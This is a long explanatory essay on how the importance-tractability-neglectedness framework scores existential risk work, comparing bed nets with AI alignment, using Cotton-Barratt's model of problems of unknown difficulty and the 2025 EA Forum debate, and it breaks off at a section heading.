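# Applying tractability-based prioritisation to existential risk work

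## How tractability is scored, and what existential risk work lacks

The three-factor framework is a method for deciding which of the world's problems should get extra money or working time. It rates each problem on importance, tractability and neglectedness, and is often called ITN or INT. Some large philanthropic funders rely on it, but most of its users are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They developed it for charitable giving and career advice and soon applied it to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To use it for these risks, someone has to estimate how far extra resources would reduce a danger that has never occurred, and people disagree about whether anyone can make that estimate.

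### The formula

In conversation a tractable problem is just one that people can make headway on. The quantitative version of the framework needs something more exact. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the factors as ratios:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
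- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and gives the good done per extra dollar, or per extra worker if the resource is labour. Some writers call importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

Suppose a complete solution to a hypothetical problem would be worth $100 billion, the world has spent $100 million on it, and a second $100 million would solve 5% of it. Importance is then $1 billion per percentage point solved. Tractability is 5% solved for a 100% increase in resources, or 0.05 of a percentage point for each 1% increase. One extra dollar increases total resources by a hundred-millionth. Multiplying these together gives $100 billion × 0.05 ÷ 100 million, or roughly $50 of value per extra dollar. This figure is approximate because the 5% is an average over the whole second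 $100 million. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the first dollars spent probably achieve more than that average.

The three factors come from splitting up the value of one more dollar. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem and p(R) the share of it that total resources R would solve. The extra dollar is then worth V × dp/dR. Multiplying and dividing by R gives V × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R), which is importance times tractability times neglectedness. This identity holds for any smooth curve p, so it adds no information, and a ranking based on it is only as good as the estimates of the three factors.

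*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the effective altruism careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls tractability typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it is a forecast. Neglectedness can be estimated by looking up budgets and headcounts, and importance, though it involves contestable value judgements, concerns the problem as it stands. Any error in the tractability score also changes the final estimate proportionally. In the example, an extra dollar buys $5 of value if the second $100 million would solve 0.5% of the problem, and $500 if it would solve 50%.

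80,000 Hours turns the formula into a scoring rubric in which every two points represent a factor of ten, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. A problem scores 8 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, 4 for 1%, 2 for 0.1%, and 0 for 0.01%. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' total scores differ by at least 4 points. But a problem's tractability score also changes by 4 points depending on whether doubling the effort would solve 10% of it or 0.1%. Where nobody can tell which is right, error in the tractability score alone could account for the whole gap.

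### From charities to causes

The framework came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2013 GiveWell wrote that it had so far concentrated on the "easiest" interventions to have confidence in, and that it expected to move on to political advocacy and scientific research. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was then running GiveWell Labs, the branch that later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) explained why the branch had stopped looking for the best charities or projects and begun comparing whole causes. His staff had found that they could hardly judge a project without knowing the field around it, including who else was funding what. They planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who was already working on it. The detection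 of near-Earth asteroids, which pose a catastrophic risk, was among the first topics they examined.

80,000 Hours borrowed the names of the factors for its career advice. Its first version, *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, counted a cause as tractable if there were definite interventions "with strong evidence behind them", such as trial data, theory that experts widely accept, or a record of success. Another criterion was whether people making progress would be able to tell. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) applied that standard to research on cause prioritisation and marked the field down because it can be hard to tell whether such research is making progress. The philosopher William MacAskill then used the three factors in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. According to the review in Giving What We Can's *Doing Good Better* (2015), he assessed global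 catastrophic risks using the same questions he applied to extreme poverty, factory farming and criminal justice reform.

The first 80,000 Hours version avoids estimating each option's cost-effectiveness directly because most causes had very little relevant data, so a detailed model would take a long time to build and might turn out to be worthless. The later version names fields where direct estimates break down, including political advocacy, original research, and any area whose interventions nobody has studied well. The product of the three factors is itself a cost-effectiveness estimate, so anyone who really has all three already has the estimate that was supposed to be too hard to get. The defence for using the factors is that the separate questions are easier to think about. Most people would have no idea how to work out what $1,000 would achieve in AI alignment (research on making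 AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend), but they might at least attempt to say what doubling the field would do. Michael Dickens, in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016), accepts the factors on similar terms, as a proxy for marginal impact, but objects to scoring causes on each factor as if the scores mattered in themselves.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the ratios in late 2014, after the factors had been named. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records that the organisation replaced its qualitative scoring of solvability with the expected share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. The post describes this as a mathematical tidying-up that needs fewer assumptions, but acknowledges that the scores are still difficult to assign. The change was more substantial for existential risk.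 A cause without evidence-backed interventions had been, more or less by definition, not very tractable, but under the new definition it can get any score, depending on what the scorer expects.

### What bed nets have

Insecticide-treated bed nets are the standard example of highly measurable giving. They kill or repel the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Researchers have measured their effect on illness and death in randomised trials, comparing places that received nets with similar places that did not. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the evaluator approved $276 million in May 2026 for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expects them to avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, close to the average of about $4,500 that GiveWell reported for the money it directed in 2020.

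People can check each step between a donation and a life saved. For the 2026 grant, GiveWell did its deepest research on three of these steps: how far nets reduce malaria cases, how many children in particular areas catch malaria and die of it, and how long a net keeps protecting people. The baseline comes from estimates that 8.4% of children in the country die before the age of five and that malaria contributes to around 56% of those deaths. Nets wear out within a few years, so each new campaign is a chance to find out whether the last estimate was right.

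A *progress mechanism*, in the sense this example suggests, is a way of using added resources that past results show measurably reduces the problem. The tractability figure for nets summarises such a mechanism, but it involves some guesswork. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that 46 million nets, half of the total, would not otherwise reach anyone, which is a judgement about what other funders would have done. In an account of an earlier grant, GiveWell (2025) calls its estimate of how much its money speeds up distribution speculative. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) reports uncertainty about how many nets people receive and use. These doubts could substantially raise or lower the estimated cost of saving a life, but they don't call into question whether nets prevent malaria.

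The testing matters because confident expectations about what works are often wrong. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* quotes David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who estimates that perhaps three quarters or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have small or no effects, and that some do harm. His figure includes programmes backed by expert opinion.

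### What existential risk work lacks

Existential risk does well on importance, but the comparison with bed nets fails on tractability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that we should judge an action's effect on long-run welfare mainly by whether it raises or lowers this kind of risk. 80,000 Hours built that idea into its rubric, which gives the top score, 16, to a problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by 10%.

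Nobody can run a controlled trial of existential risk work, because there is only one world and so no control group, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record the result. Nor can anyone count successes. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 500 each year, and a programme of work halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 98% without the programme and 99% with it. Ten quiet years are therefore hardly any evidence that the programme worked, even though halving the risk would be enormously valuable over a long future. In many cases there is also no agreed method. People who work on AI alignment disagree about which lines of research could lead to a solution and what a solution would look like, whereas people who distribute bed nets know what the next million dollars will buy.

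These gaps vary from risk to risk. Astronomers looking for dangerous asteroids can count the objects they have found, estimate how many remain, and find more with more telescope time. In the 80,000 Hours rubric, identifying all risky asteroids is the example for an importance score of 4, while eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics is the example for a score of 16, a difference that represents a factor of a million. The scores are rough, and 80,000 Hours says that its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date, but they suggest that the risk with the clearest route to progress is also one of the smallest.

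### Proven methods, plausible approaches and no plan

Much of the disagreement comes from treating very different situations as if a tractability score meant the same thing in each.

Some work scales up a proven method, as the bed-net programmes do and asteroid detection mostly does. The tractability figure for such work is based on past results, and the main uncertainty is how quickly returns fall as the work expands.

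Other problems need solving only once, and people have plausible approaches to them. Before there was a malaria vaccine, for example, no past campaign could show what the next dollar of vaccine research would do. 80,000 Hours scores such problems by *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem therefore scores the same as a certain 10% reduction. The probability has to come from judgement, ideally from a survey of experts. Neglectedness is also measured differently. For bed nets, the measure is spending within the life of one round of nets, while for a one-off discovery, 80,000 Hours counts everything ever spent on the question.

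Some problems have no plan of attack. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful to have but which nobody has any idea how to build. This example conflates two situations. Physicists are highly confident that perpetual motion is impossible, so its tractability is practically zero. If a problem may well be soluble but nobody knows how to approach it, its tractability is unknown, which is not the same as low. An estimator then has no list of approaches to assign probabilities to, and can only draw analogies with other problems that once looked hopeless.

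Robert Wiblin, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours presentation of the framework, noticed part of this difficulty early. In a January 2016 post on the EA Forum, he used the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. He argued that when GiveDirectly was first developing and studying its method, the right measure of importance was the whole population that might benefit if the method caught on, about one to two billion people. Once the method was established and the charity was only expanding, the right measure was how poor its actual recipients were. Wiblin concluded that comparing the invention of something new with the scaling up of something that exists would strain any framework he knew of. His point was about importance, but it also applies to tractability. A ranking that compares bed nets with AI alignment estimates the share of the problem solved from trials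 for bed nets and from opinion for AI alignment. Once both estimates are converted to points on a scale, the total scores don't show this difference.

### A difference of degree

Other areas of charity, besides existential risk, also lack good measurements. 80,000 Hours points out in its career guide that funding only work with rigorous evidence behind it would exclude all research and advocacy, which have historically been among the most powerful ways of doing good. When Karnofsky rated political causes in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), tractability meant the prospects of winning a policy change. He thought his team could identify causes with an unusual window of opportunity and causes stuck in a stalemate, but could say little about the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that the funder now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its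 early years, because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Its example is the campaign for more housing in American cities, which the funder backed early and which has since won major changes in New York and California.

Medical research has no proven mechanism for the next discovery either, but it has a long series of earlier discoveries, and 80,000 Hours accepts a strong track record in a related area as grounds for expecting progress. Housing campaigners can see afterwards whether a bill passes. Proof in advance is therefore rarer in philanthropy than the bed-net example suggests. Much existential risk work differs from these fields because it also lacks proof afterwards and a long list of similar problems that people have already solved.

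Defenders and critics of the framework disagree about whether its tractability part still works for such risks. Defenders say the formula requires only an expected share, not a proven mechanism, and that people can form reasonable expectations about a one-off problem before anyone has solved it. Critics say an expectation with no results behind it is a guess, and that multiplying it by an enormous importance score produces a ranking that looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge supports.

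## Expected returns when the difficulty of a problem is unknown

The best theoretical case for giving existential risk work a tractability score comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 series of posts on how to prioritise problems of unknown difficulty. He argued that someone who has no idea how much work a problem will take should expect roughly the same chance of success from every doubling of the total effort. With that and a few other guesses, they can estimate the value of an extra dollar even if the field has no record of past progress.

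### A threshold nobody can see

Cotton-Barratt uses the term *problems of unknown difficulty* for one-off problems whose required effort is uncertain even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers. As a rough test, he suggests that for any amount X, the chance that the difficulty lies between X and 10X should be at most 30%. Giving a laptop to every child doesn't qualify, because anyone could estimate the cost fairly well, however large it is.

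In his model each problem has a threshold, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the expected chance of success rises smoothly with spending, even though actual success will come in a single step. To get a formula, Cotton-Barratt assumes that D lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and that every factor of ten within those limits is equally likely to contain it. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches z is then

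P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose x is $1 million and y is $10 billion. The limits are four factors of ten apart, so each factor of ten has a 25% chance of containing D, and spending the first $100 million gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Returns are called *logarithmic* when every doubling of total resources yields the same expected gain. Each extra dollar adds less as the total grows, because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before.

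Now suppose researchers have spent $100 million and failed. They have learned that D is above $100 million, so all the probability now lies in the upper half of the range. An extra dollar now has a chance of 1/(z × ln(y/z)) of solving the problem, and the next doubling has a 15% chance, twice the original figure. Under the model, this failure is a good sign for further spending, though most people would take it as a bad one, because a solution is assumed to exist below y. Dropping that assumption only partly restores the common-sense view. If the problem initially had a 50% chance of being soluble for under $10 billion, the failure lowers that chance to 33%, but the chance that the next doubling succeeds still rises from about 3.8% to 5%.

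Cotton-Barratt also considers a more extreme case, in which people have no idea of the scale of D and so can't put limits on it. Their beliefs after z of failed spending then follow a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values. An extra unit of resources has an α/z chance of success, where α describes how thin the tail is. The chance that the next doubling of total spending succeeds stays the same however long the failures go on, at about 10% if α is 0.15. Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed a Pareto distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose artificial intelligence. Cotton-Barratt objects that the distribution implies that the problem is certainly soluble, and that there is a real chance of success at any minute, when researchers can often see that they are nowhere near. He also finds it hard to say what α should be without looking at a broad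 class of problems that people have already solved.

Both versions make the chance of success per dollar proportional to 1/z, the inverse of what people have already spent. This result assumes ignorance about the problem's difficulty, and it fails when people know something about the problem's structure. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but it was obvious that going from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute one, since billions of people needed doses. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have done so. Cotton-Barratt gives two general cases like this. If part of a task is repetitive and has a known cost, no solution can cost less than that. If a slow but certain method exists, the probability of success is concentrated at that method's cost.

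### From a chance of success to a value per dollar

If nobody does a piece of research today, somebody will usually do it later, so what an extra dollar buys is an earlier solution. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares spending a dollar now with keeping it for a year and spending it then. He writes the extra chance of success this year as k/z, where k is a constant, and calls the benefit of having the solution a year sooner B. The dollar's expected benefit is then

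kB/z

and the alternative is a year's interest. At an interest rate of 3% and a k of 1/15, research beats waiting until total spending reaches about twice the benefit that a solution would produce in a year.

The three parts of this expression match the three-factor framework. B is the importance of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence that it is robust. He thought the bigger gain was a way to put a number on tractability, which nobody had known how to do. In his model

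k = θp / ln(y/z)

Here p is the probability that someone solves the problem by the time total spending reaches y. The logarithm reflects how long the wait may be. The last term, θ, corrects for cases where the log-uniform assumption is badly wrong, especially where success is not yet plausible at resource levels close to today's.

A perpetual motion machine has a tiny p. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody could do it soon, so θ is tiny instead. For a problem that is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy, the only remaining factor is the logarithm, which varies little. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than neglectedness and importance. He called this fortunate, because estimating how much more work a problem needs involves more guesswork than estimating either of the other two.

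When the formula is applied to an existential risk, B depends on when the danger arises. For a danger that is present every year, such as an asteroid impact, having a solution a year sooner is worth the chance of the catastrophe in that year multiplied by everything it would destroy. For a danger that begins when a new technology arrives, a solution that comes ten years early may be worth no more than one that comes a year early, and one that comes a year late may be worth nothing. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should do the work early and favour risks that might arrive early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later. A score based on kB/z does not account for the deadline unless the scorer includes it in B.

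### The fusion example

Most problems already have other funders. In that case an extra dollar brings the solution forward by a fraction of a year, namely one dollar divided by annual spending at the time of the discovery. If spending grows at a steady rate and D is log-uniform between today's total and y, the expected value of the dollar is approximately

pB / (R × ln(y/z))

where R is current annual spending and B is the annual benefit of a solution. An early solution also frees later money for other uses, but Cotton-Barratt expects this to change the answer by less than a factor of two in most cases.

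He illustrates the formula with nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working technology would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of value for every dollar spent. He offers the inputs as rough guesses and thinks the modelling assumptions add an error of perhaps a factor of two or three. The first row below uses his inputs, and the others apply his model to different ones to show which guesses matter most.

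| Assumptions | Value per dollar |
|---|---|
| Original: 50% chance of success within 100 times past spending | $22 |
| 50% chance within 10,000 times past spending | $11 |
| 50% chance within 1,000,000 times past spending | $7 |
| 0.5% chance within 100 times past spending | $0.22 |
| 50% chance within 100 times past spending, but none until the total has grown tenfold | $4 |
| 50% chance within 10,000 times past spending, but none until the total has grown a hundredfold | about $0.20 |

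Raising the upper limit from 100 to 10,000 times past spending only halves the estimated value, because the logarithm goes from 4.6 to 9.2. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.005 divides the value by 100. A delay before success becomes possible also lowers it. If cumulative spending must first grow tenfold, the value falls to $4, and if spending must first grow a hundredfold, as in the last row, the value is about as low as with p at 0.005. A dollar added today brings a discovery forward by only a hundredth as much if the field is spending a hundred times as much each year when the discovery comes. The logarithm therefore reduces the effect of errors about how hard a soluble problem is, but not of errors about whether the problem is soluble at all or whether a solution is within reach.

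If the other inputs are held fixed, fusion research stops repaying its cost when p falls below about 2.3%. Few physicists would put p that low, since fusion powers the Sun and the remaining question is whether engineers can make it cheap. Optimists and pessimists about AI alignment have no comparable fact to agree on. If one of them puts p at 50% and another at 0.5%, the formula gives them expected returns that also differ by a factor of 100.

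### The hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa drew a stronger practical conclusion from logarithmic returns. In a May 2022 post listed on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, he argued that most problems fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. He imagined someone who accepts that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but thinks B should still get a third as much money as A, because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thought a 100-fold difference in tractability was a much bolder claim than people realised. Differences in size of around 300-fold, however, are common. Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%, while Kwa reported that many alignment researchers put the figure for AI at around 30%.

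Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved with one doubling of resources. A problem would be ten times less tractable if ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, produced an expected gain of only 10%. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on almost anything that is possible in principle, including starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be practically certain to be solved with one doubling, and such opportunities are rare among large, neglected problems. Most problems that people analyse should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline, whereas the 80,000 Hours rubric spans a factor of 10,000.

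Cotton-Barratt's formula shows why the range comes out so narrow. If a problem is certainly soluble, the chance that the next doubling solves it is roughly ln 2 divided by ln(y/z). To bring that down to 1%, the upper limit would have to be about 10³⁰ times everything spent so far, and no real uncertainty about cost is that wide. But the chance also falls to 1% if the upper limit is a modest 1,000 times past spending and the problem has only a 10% chance of being soluble within it. A commenter asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion. He replied that he was assuming something which implied it, and that is fair as far as it goes, but the assumption excludes exactly the doubts that critics have about existential risk. The range applies to problems that someone already believes to be soluble with logarithmic returns. (It is also easy to misuse for all-or-nothing problems, whose value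 comes almost entirely from a complete solution.)

Kwa lists three exceptions. First, returns may be far from logarithmic. If the problem is a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, each truckload costs about the same to remove until the pile is gone, and the useful figure is the share removed per dollar. Second, a problem may be impossible. Third, there may be no plan of attack. Here Kwa quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them, although success at any of these would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Even if physics allows teleportation, someone who wanted to research it today could only study some branch of physics and hope that a new theory turned up.

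### Which exceptions apply to which risks

Searching for dangerous asteroids is a little like clearing the rubbish pile, although the last few objects take more effort to find than the first. Astronomers can estimate the returns directly, so they hardly need a model for problems of unknown difficulty. The logarithmic formula could even mislead them when the survey is nearly complete, because it implies that the next doubling of effort will be worth as much as earlier ones.

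Some work on pandemics also has fairly predictable costs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives the examples of stockpiling protective equipment, building bunkers and subsidising far-UVC lighting, which can disinfect air. A single company, foundation or government can do any of these without persuading the rest of the world. Preventing anyone from ever making a dangerous pathogen looks much harder, so a tractability score for pandemic work will depend on which of these the scorer has in mind. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the ways of reducing extinction risk into preventing catastrophes, responding to them before they become global, and making humanity resilient to the ones that do. For a given risk, there can be a good plan for one of these stages and none for another.

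Nuclear war fits the model less neatly. The model assumes that a solved problem stays solved, but states can leave the treaties meant to help prevent nuclear war and rebuild their arsenals. Cotton-Barratt does allow that seeking systemic change through political lobbying can count as a problem of unknown difficulty. The model is therefore better suited to estimating the chance of securing one particular agreement than to estimating how much of the total risk another billion dollars would remove.

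AI alignment is the hardest to place. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, has said that the institute sees no promising way to attack the core of the problem, which sounds like Hamming's exception. Forethought disagrees, pointing out that researchers can study smaller versions of the problem in current AI models and develop tools, such as methods for working out what a neural network is computing, that might carry over to much more capable systems.

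Much depends on whether the smaller versions contain the hard part. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2014 that a question may divide neatly into sub-questions but have essentially all its difficulty in one of them, so that solving the others helps only a little. If alignment is like that, a great deal of visible progress could barely change p and θ. If it isn't, alignment belongs in Kwa's range with other hard research problems. Assuming logarithmic returns can't settle which is right, because whether to make that assumption depends on the answer.

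### Evidence from fields that have solved many problems

The argument from ignorance would be more convincing if real research showed the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt looked for it and proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", according to which the output of a field with many different problems rises with the logarithm of the resources invested. He compared it to Moore's law, meaning that it is only a decent first approximation. The simplest check uses fields whose resources grow exponentially. Their resources double at regular intervals, so if every doubling adds the same amount of output, output per year should be constant.

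The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported this pattern in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, where he found that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. The number of drugs approved each year in the United States has similarly stayed roughly steady despite rapidly growing spending. A related pattern in manufacturing is the experience curve, in which each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt derives this from logarithmic returns by assuming that firms learn in proportion to how much they make and that independent improvements multiply. Kwa cites the proof dates of well-known mathematical conjectures, a roughly constant percentage of which are proved each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

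None of these is strong evidence that extra resources cause the extra output. Logarithmic returns could explain why drug approvals held steady while spending rose, but the same would happen if approvals depended mainly on progress in biology or on regulators' requirements, and the extra money made little difference. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the causes are disputed. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors in various fields. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones, where each doubling of contributors would add about 41% more first-rate contributors than the previous doubling. A similar pattern in existential risk work would be good news for its small fields, although the number of eminent contributors is a poor measure of how much a danger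 has fallen.

The theory behind the law also limits the conclusions the law can support. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems range in difficulty over several factors of ten, with a similar number at each level and no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution would do. Solving the problems at each level then takes about ten times the resources of the level before and yields roughly the same benefit. He found that this pattern roughly holds whether researchers choose the best problems first, choose the easiest first, or work on everything at once. In one simulation with 100 problems, working on everything at once made returns fall more slowly than logarithmically. Doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

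He has to assume, though, that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. If one is, returns jump when it is made instead of following a smooth curve. For those cases he recommends going back to the model of a single problem with a hidden threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover a field working on one decisive unsolved problem, and a long series of drug approvals doesn't confirm that it applies there.

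Solved problems may be of only limited use as a reference class for AI alignment. If alignment were a typical draw from the problems that scientists have taken on, the spread of difficulty among those problems would be a sensible guide to how much work it might need, but the usual records include only successes. A list of approved drugs leaves out the diseases for which nobody has found a treatment, and a list of first-rate discoveries leaves out the questions nobody could answer. Such records provide some evidence of how widely difficulty varies among soluble problems, but the logarithm in the formula already makes that variation unimportant. They contain little information about p. The mathematical conjectures are better in this respect, because a list drawn up in advance can include the ones that are still open. But mathematicians state conjectures precisely and can check a proof once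 they have it, while alignment researchers don't yet agree on what would count as a solution.

People can use the logarithmic law to turn an observed rate of progress into an estimate of what more money would do. Suppose medical research spending has grown by 3% a year and the research has added about six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. Cotton-Barratt calculates that each 3% increase in the total has then yielded about 0.6 months of healthy life. Existential risks usually have no observed rate of progress, so someone has to supply an estimate instead.

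### Whether past spending makes new spending less valuable

*Against neglectedness*, an essay written in response to 80,000 Hours, questions a different part of the framework, the assumption that money already spent on a problem lowers the value of the next dollar. It focuses on what it calls clustered value problems, where work does little or no good until the last piece is in place. Its examples include developing a vaccine and getting AI research right in a world where any small error could be fatal. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, someone has to do all of it, and every hour contributes equally to the result, so diminishing returns don't apply.

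When people know how much work a problem needs, early and late spending are equally useful. If a vaccine programme will certainly cost $2 billion, the second billion is as useful as the first. Cotton-Barratt's model also has a fixed threshold, but nobody knows where it is, so early spending has a higher expected return. If the problem happens to be easy, the first million dollars has a reasonable chance of being enough. Once people have spent a billion without solving the problem, they know it isn't easy, and another million covers only a small part of the much larger range of costs that remain. The factor of 1/z in this model therefore doesn't depend on people having taken the best opportunities first. The model also implies that neglectedness should count for less as people learn more about the cost of a solution.

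The essay also points out that percentage increases make no sense for a problem on which nobody has spent anything, since any contribution is an infinite increase. The log-uniform model therefore needs a lower limit, x, because its curve can't extend down to zero. Below x, an extra dollar has no immediate chance of solving the problem. This matters for a tiny field, where the estimated value of ten researchers can change enormously depending on whether they are past the lower limit or far short of it. The value of z also depends on whether the scorer counts only dedicated researchers or everybody whose work might turn out to be relevant.

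The essay's more general objection is that 80,000 Hours built diminishing returns, which are an empirical claim, into the definition of the factors. Returns can rise for a while, because a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are promising, and because larger organisations can take on risky work that a new one couldn't justify. Large problems also absorb more resources before returns fall. The essay's example is global governance, where there is far more to do than in eliminating a single parasitic disease. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that even where returns diminish, neglected causes need not be better at the margin, because a crowded field with excellent opportunities can still offer more per dollar than an empty field with poor ones.

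These objections do not undermine the framework's arithmetic, but they give less reason to trust a score calculated by multiplying a figure based on a cause's current resources by a middling tractability estimate. In a reply, 80,000 Hours accepted that such issues probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reversed the order. It added that its overall judgement already put the two closer together than the raw scores would.

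### The 2025 debate

The idea that little-known problems deserve a middling score by default came up again in March 2025, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The event asked users whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill defended the second kind of work in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held as part of the week. He argued that where people have done very little in an area, its expected tractability can hardly be very low, because they know so little about it that they should give significant weight to the possibility that it is fairly tractable. He thought this was enough to justify at least some spending to find out.

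His argument holds as long as the weight is significant. Someone who gives a problem a 10% chance of having Kwa's baseline tractability and a 90% chance of being hopeless should expect 1% of it to be solved per doubling, which is only ten times below the baseline. To get a thousand times below it, they would have to be 99.9% sure that the problem was hopeless. Few people could claim that much confidence about a subject that hardly anyone has studied.

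But a lack of work can be evidence that a problem is hard to make progress on. Hamming's colleagues did no work on antigravity because capable people had considered the problem and seen no way to approach it. An outsider who saw only that nobody was working on it would have been wrong to conclude that its tractability was unknown. Other areas are neglected because no organisation is able to spend the money. MacAskill's argument works best for problems that people have overlooked for reasons unrelated to tractability, for instance because the beneficiaries don't vote or the subject sounds like science fiction.

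MacAskill said the track record moved him most. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens had seemed very intractable, with hardly anywhere to donate or work, and he had been sceptical. He now thinks he was wrong, because research clarified what might help, machine learning advanced, and people founded organisations that could use money and staff. This is good evidence that a field can go from having no obvious projects to having many, but weaker evidence about tractability as defined in the formula. His examples show that people can now spend money on these risks, but he does not measure how far the risks have fallen as a result, and he mentions no areas that looked hopeless and stayed that way.

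Forethought published a fuller version of the case in August 2025, including Kwa's hundredfold argument and Hamming's exception. It says that tractability generally varies less than the other factors, but estimates that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. It calls this estimate its least certain figure and the place where its case would most likely fail. People already want to stay alive, so understanding the danger better may be enough to mobilise them, and some protective measures need no international agreement. Deciding who governs distant space, or what rights AI systems should have, would mean persuading many people who don't currently care.

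In the same debate, David Manheim argued in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025) that reducing existential risk is considerably more tractable than improving the long-term future. People know what the most plausible dangers are and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. Biosecurity and AI safety offer specific places to intervene. The future after survival is open-ended by comparison. Nobody has a record of steering complex civilisations over thousands of years, and many interventions could help in some futures and do harm in others. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, made the related point in the symposium that extinction is permanent, whereas an improvement in values or institutions may fade unless something locks it in.

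Manheim's argument supports ranking existential risk work as easier than guiding civilisation for millennia, but it gives no number for either. Existential risk work could be far easier and still have a very small p. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also thought Manheim overstated how well people understand the sources of risk. He quoted the review paper Manheim relied on, which says that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent at all, and that this creates deep uncertainty. Manheim replied that the passage was about threats of human origin, which the paper treats as the critical ones. His reply answers the charge that nobody has identified the main dangers, but it doesn't show how much anyone can reduce a danger with no precedent.

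Another commenter, Maxime Riché, pointed out that the two options overlap. Many people would count AI alignment research as both improving the long-term future and preventing a catastrophe. If the same research appears under both headings, it can't be tractable under one and intractable under the other. Manheim replied that his post did not make the distinction Riché had introduced, and that Riché had looked only at AI. Riché's objection still matters when assigning scores, because a broad heading such as "existential risk" can get a high tractability rating from stockpiles and disinfecting lights while most of its importance comes from AI.

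## What counts as solving part of the problem

Tractability is a percentage, and the scorer has to decide what it is a percentage of. This is easy for bed nets, where the problem is malaria deaths in one country during the few years that a round of nets lasts. For an existential risk, the scorer has to decide how much the problem includes, whether a partial solution is worth anything, and how many years or centuries of risk to count. Two people who agree on exactly what a project will achieve can still give it scores that differ by many orders of magnitude.

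### Where the problem ends

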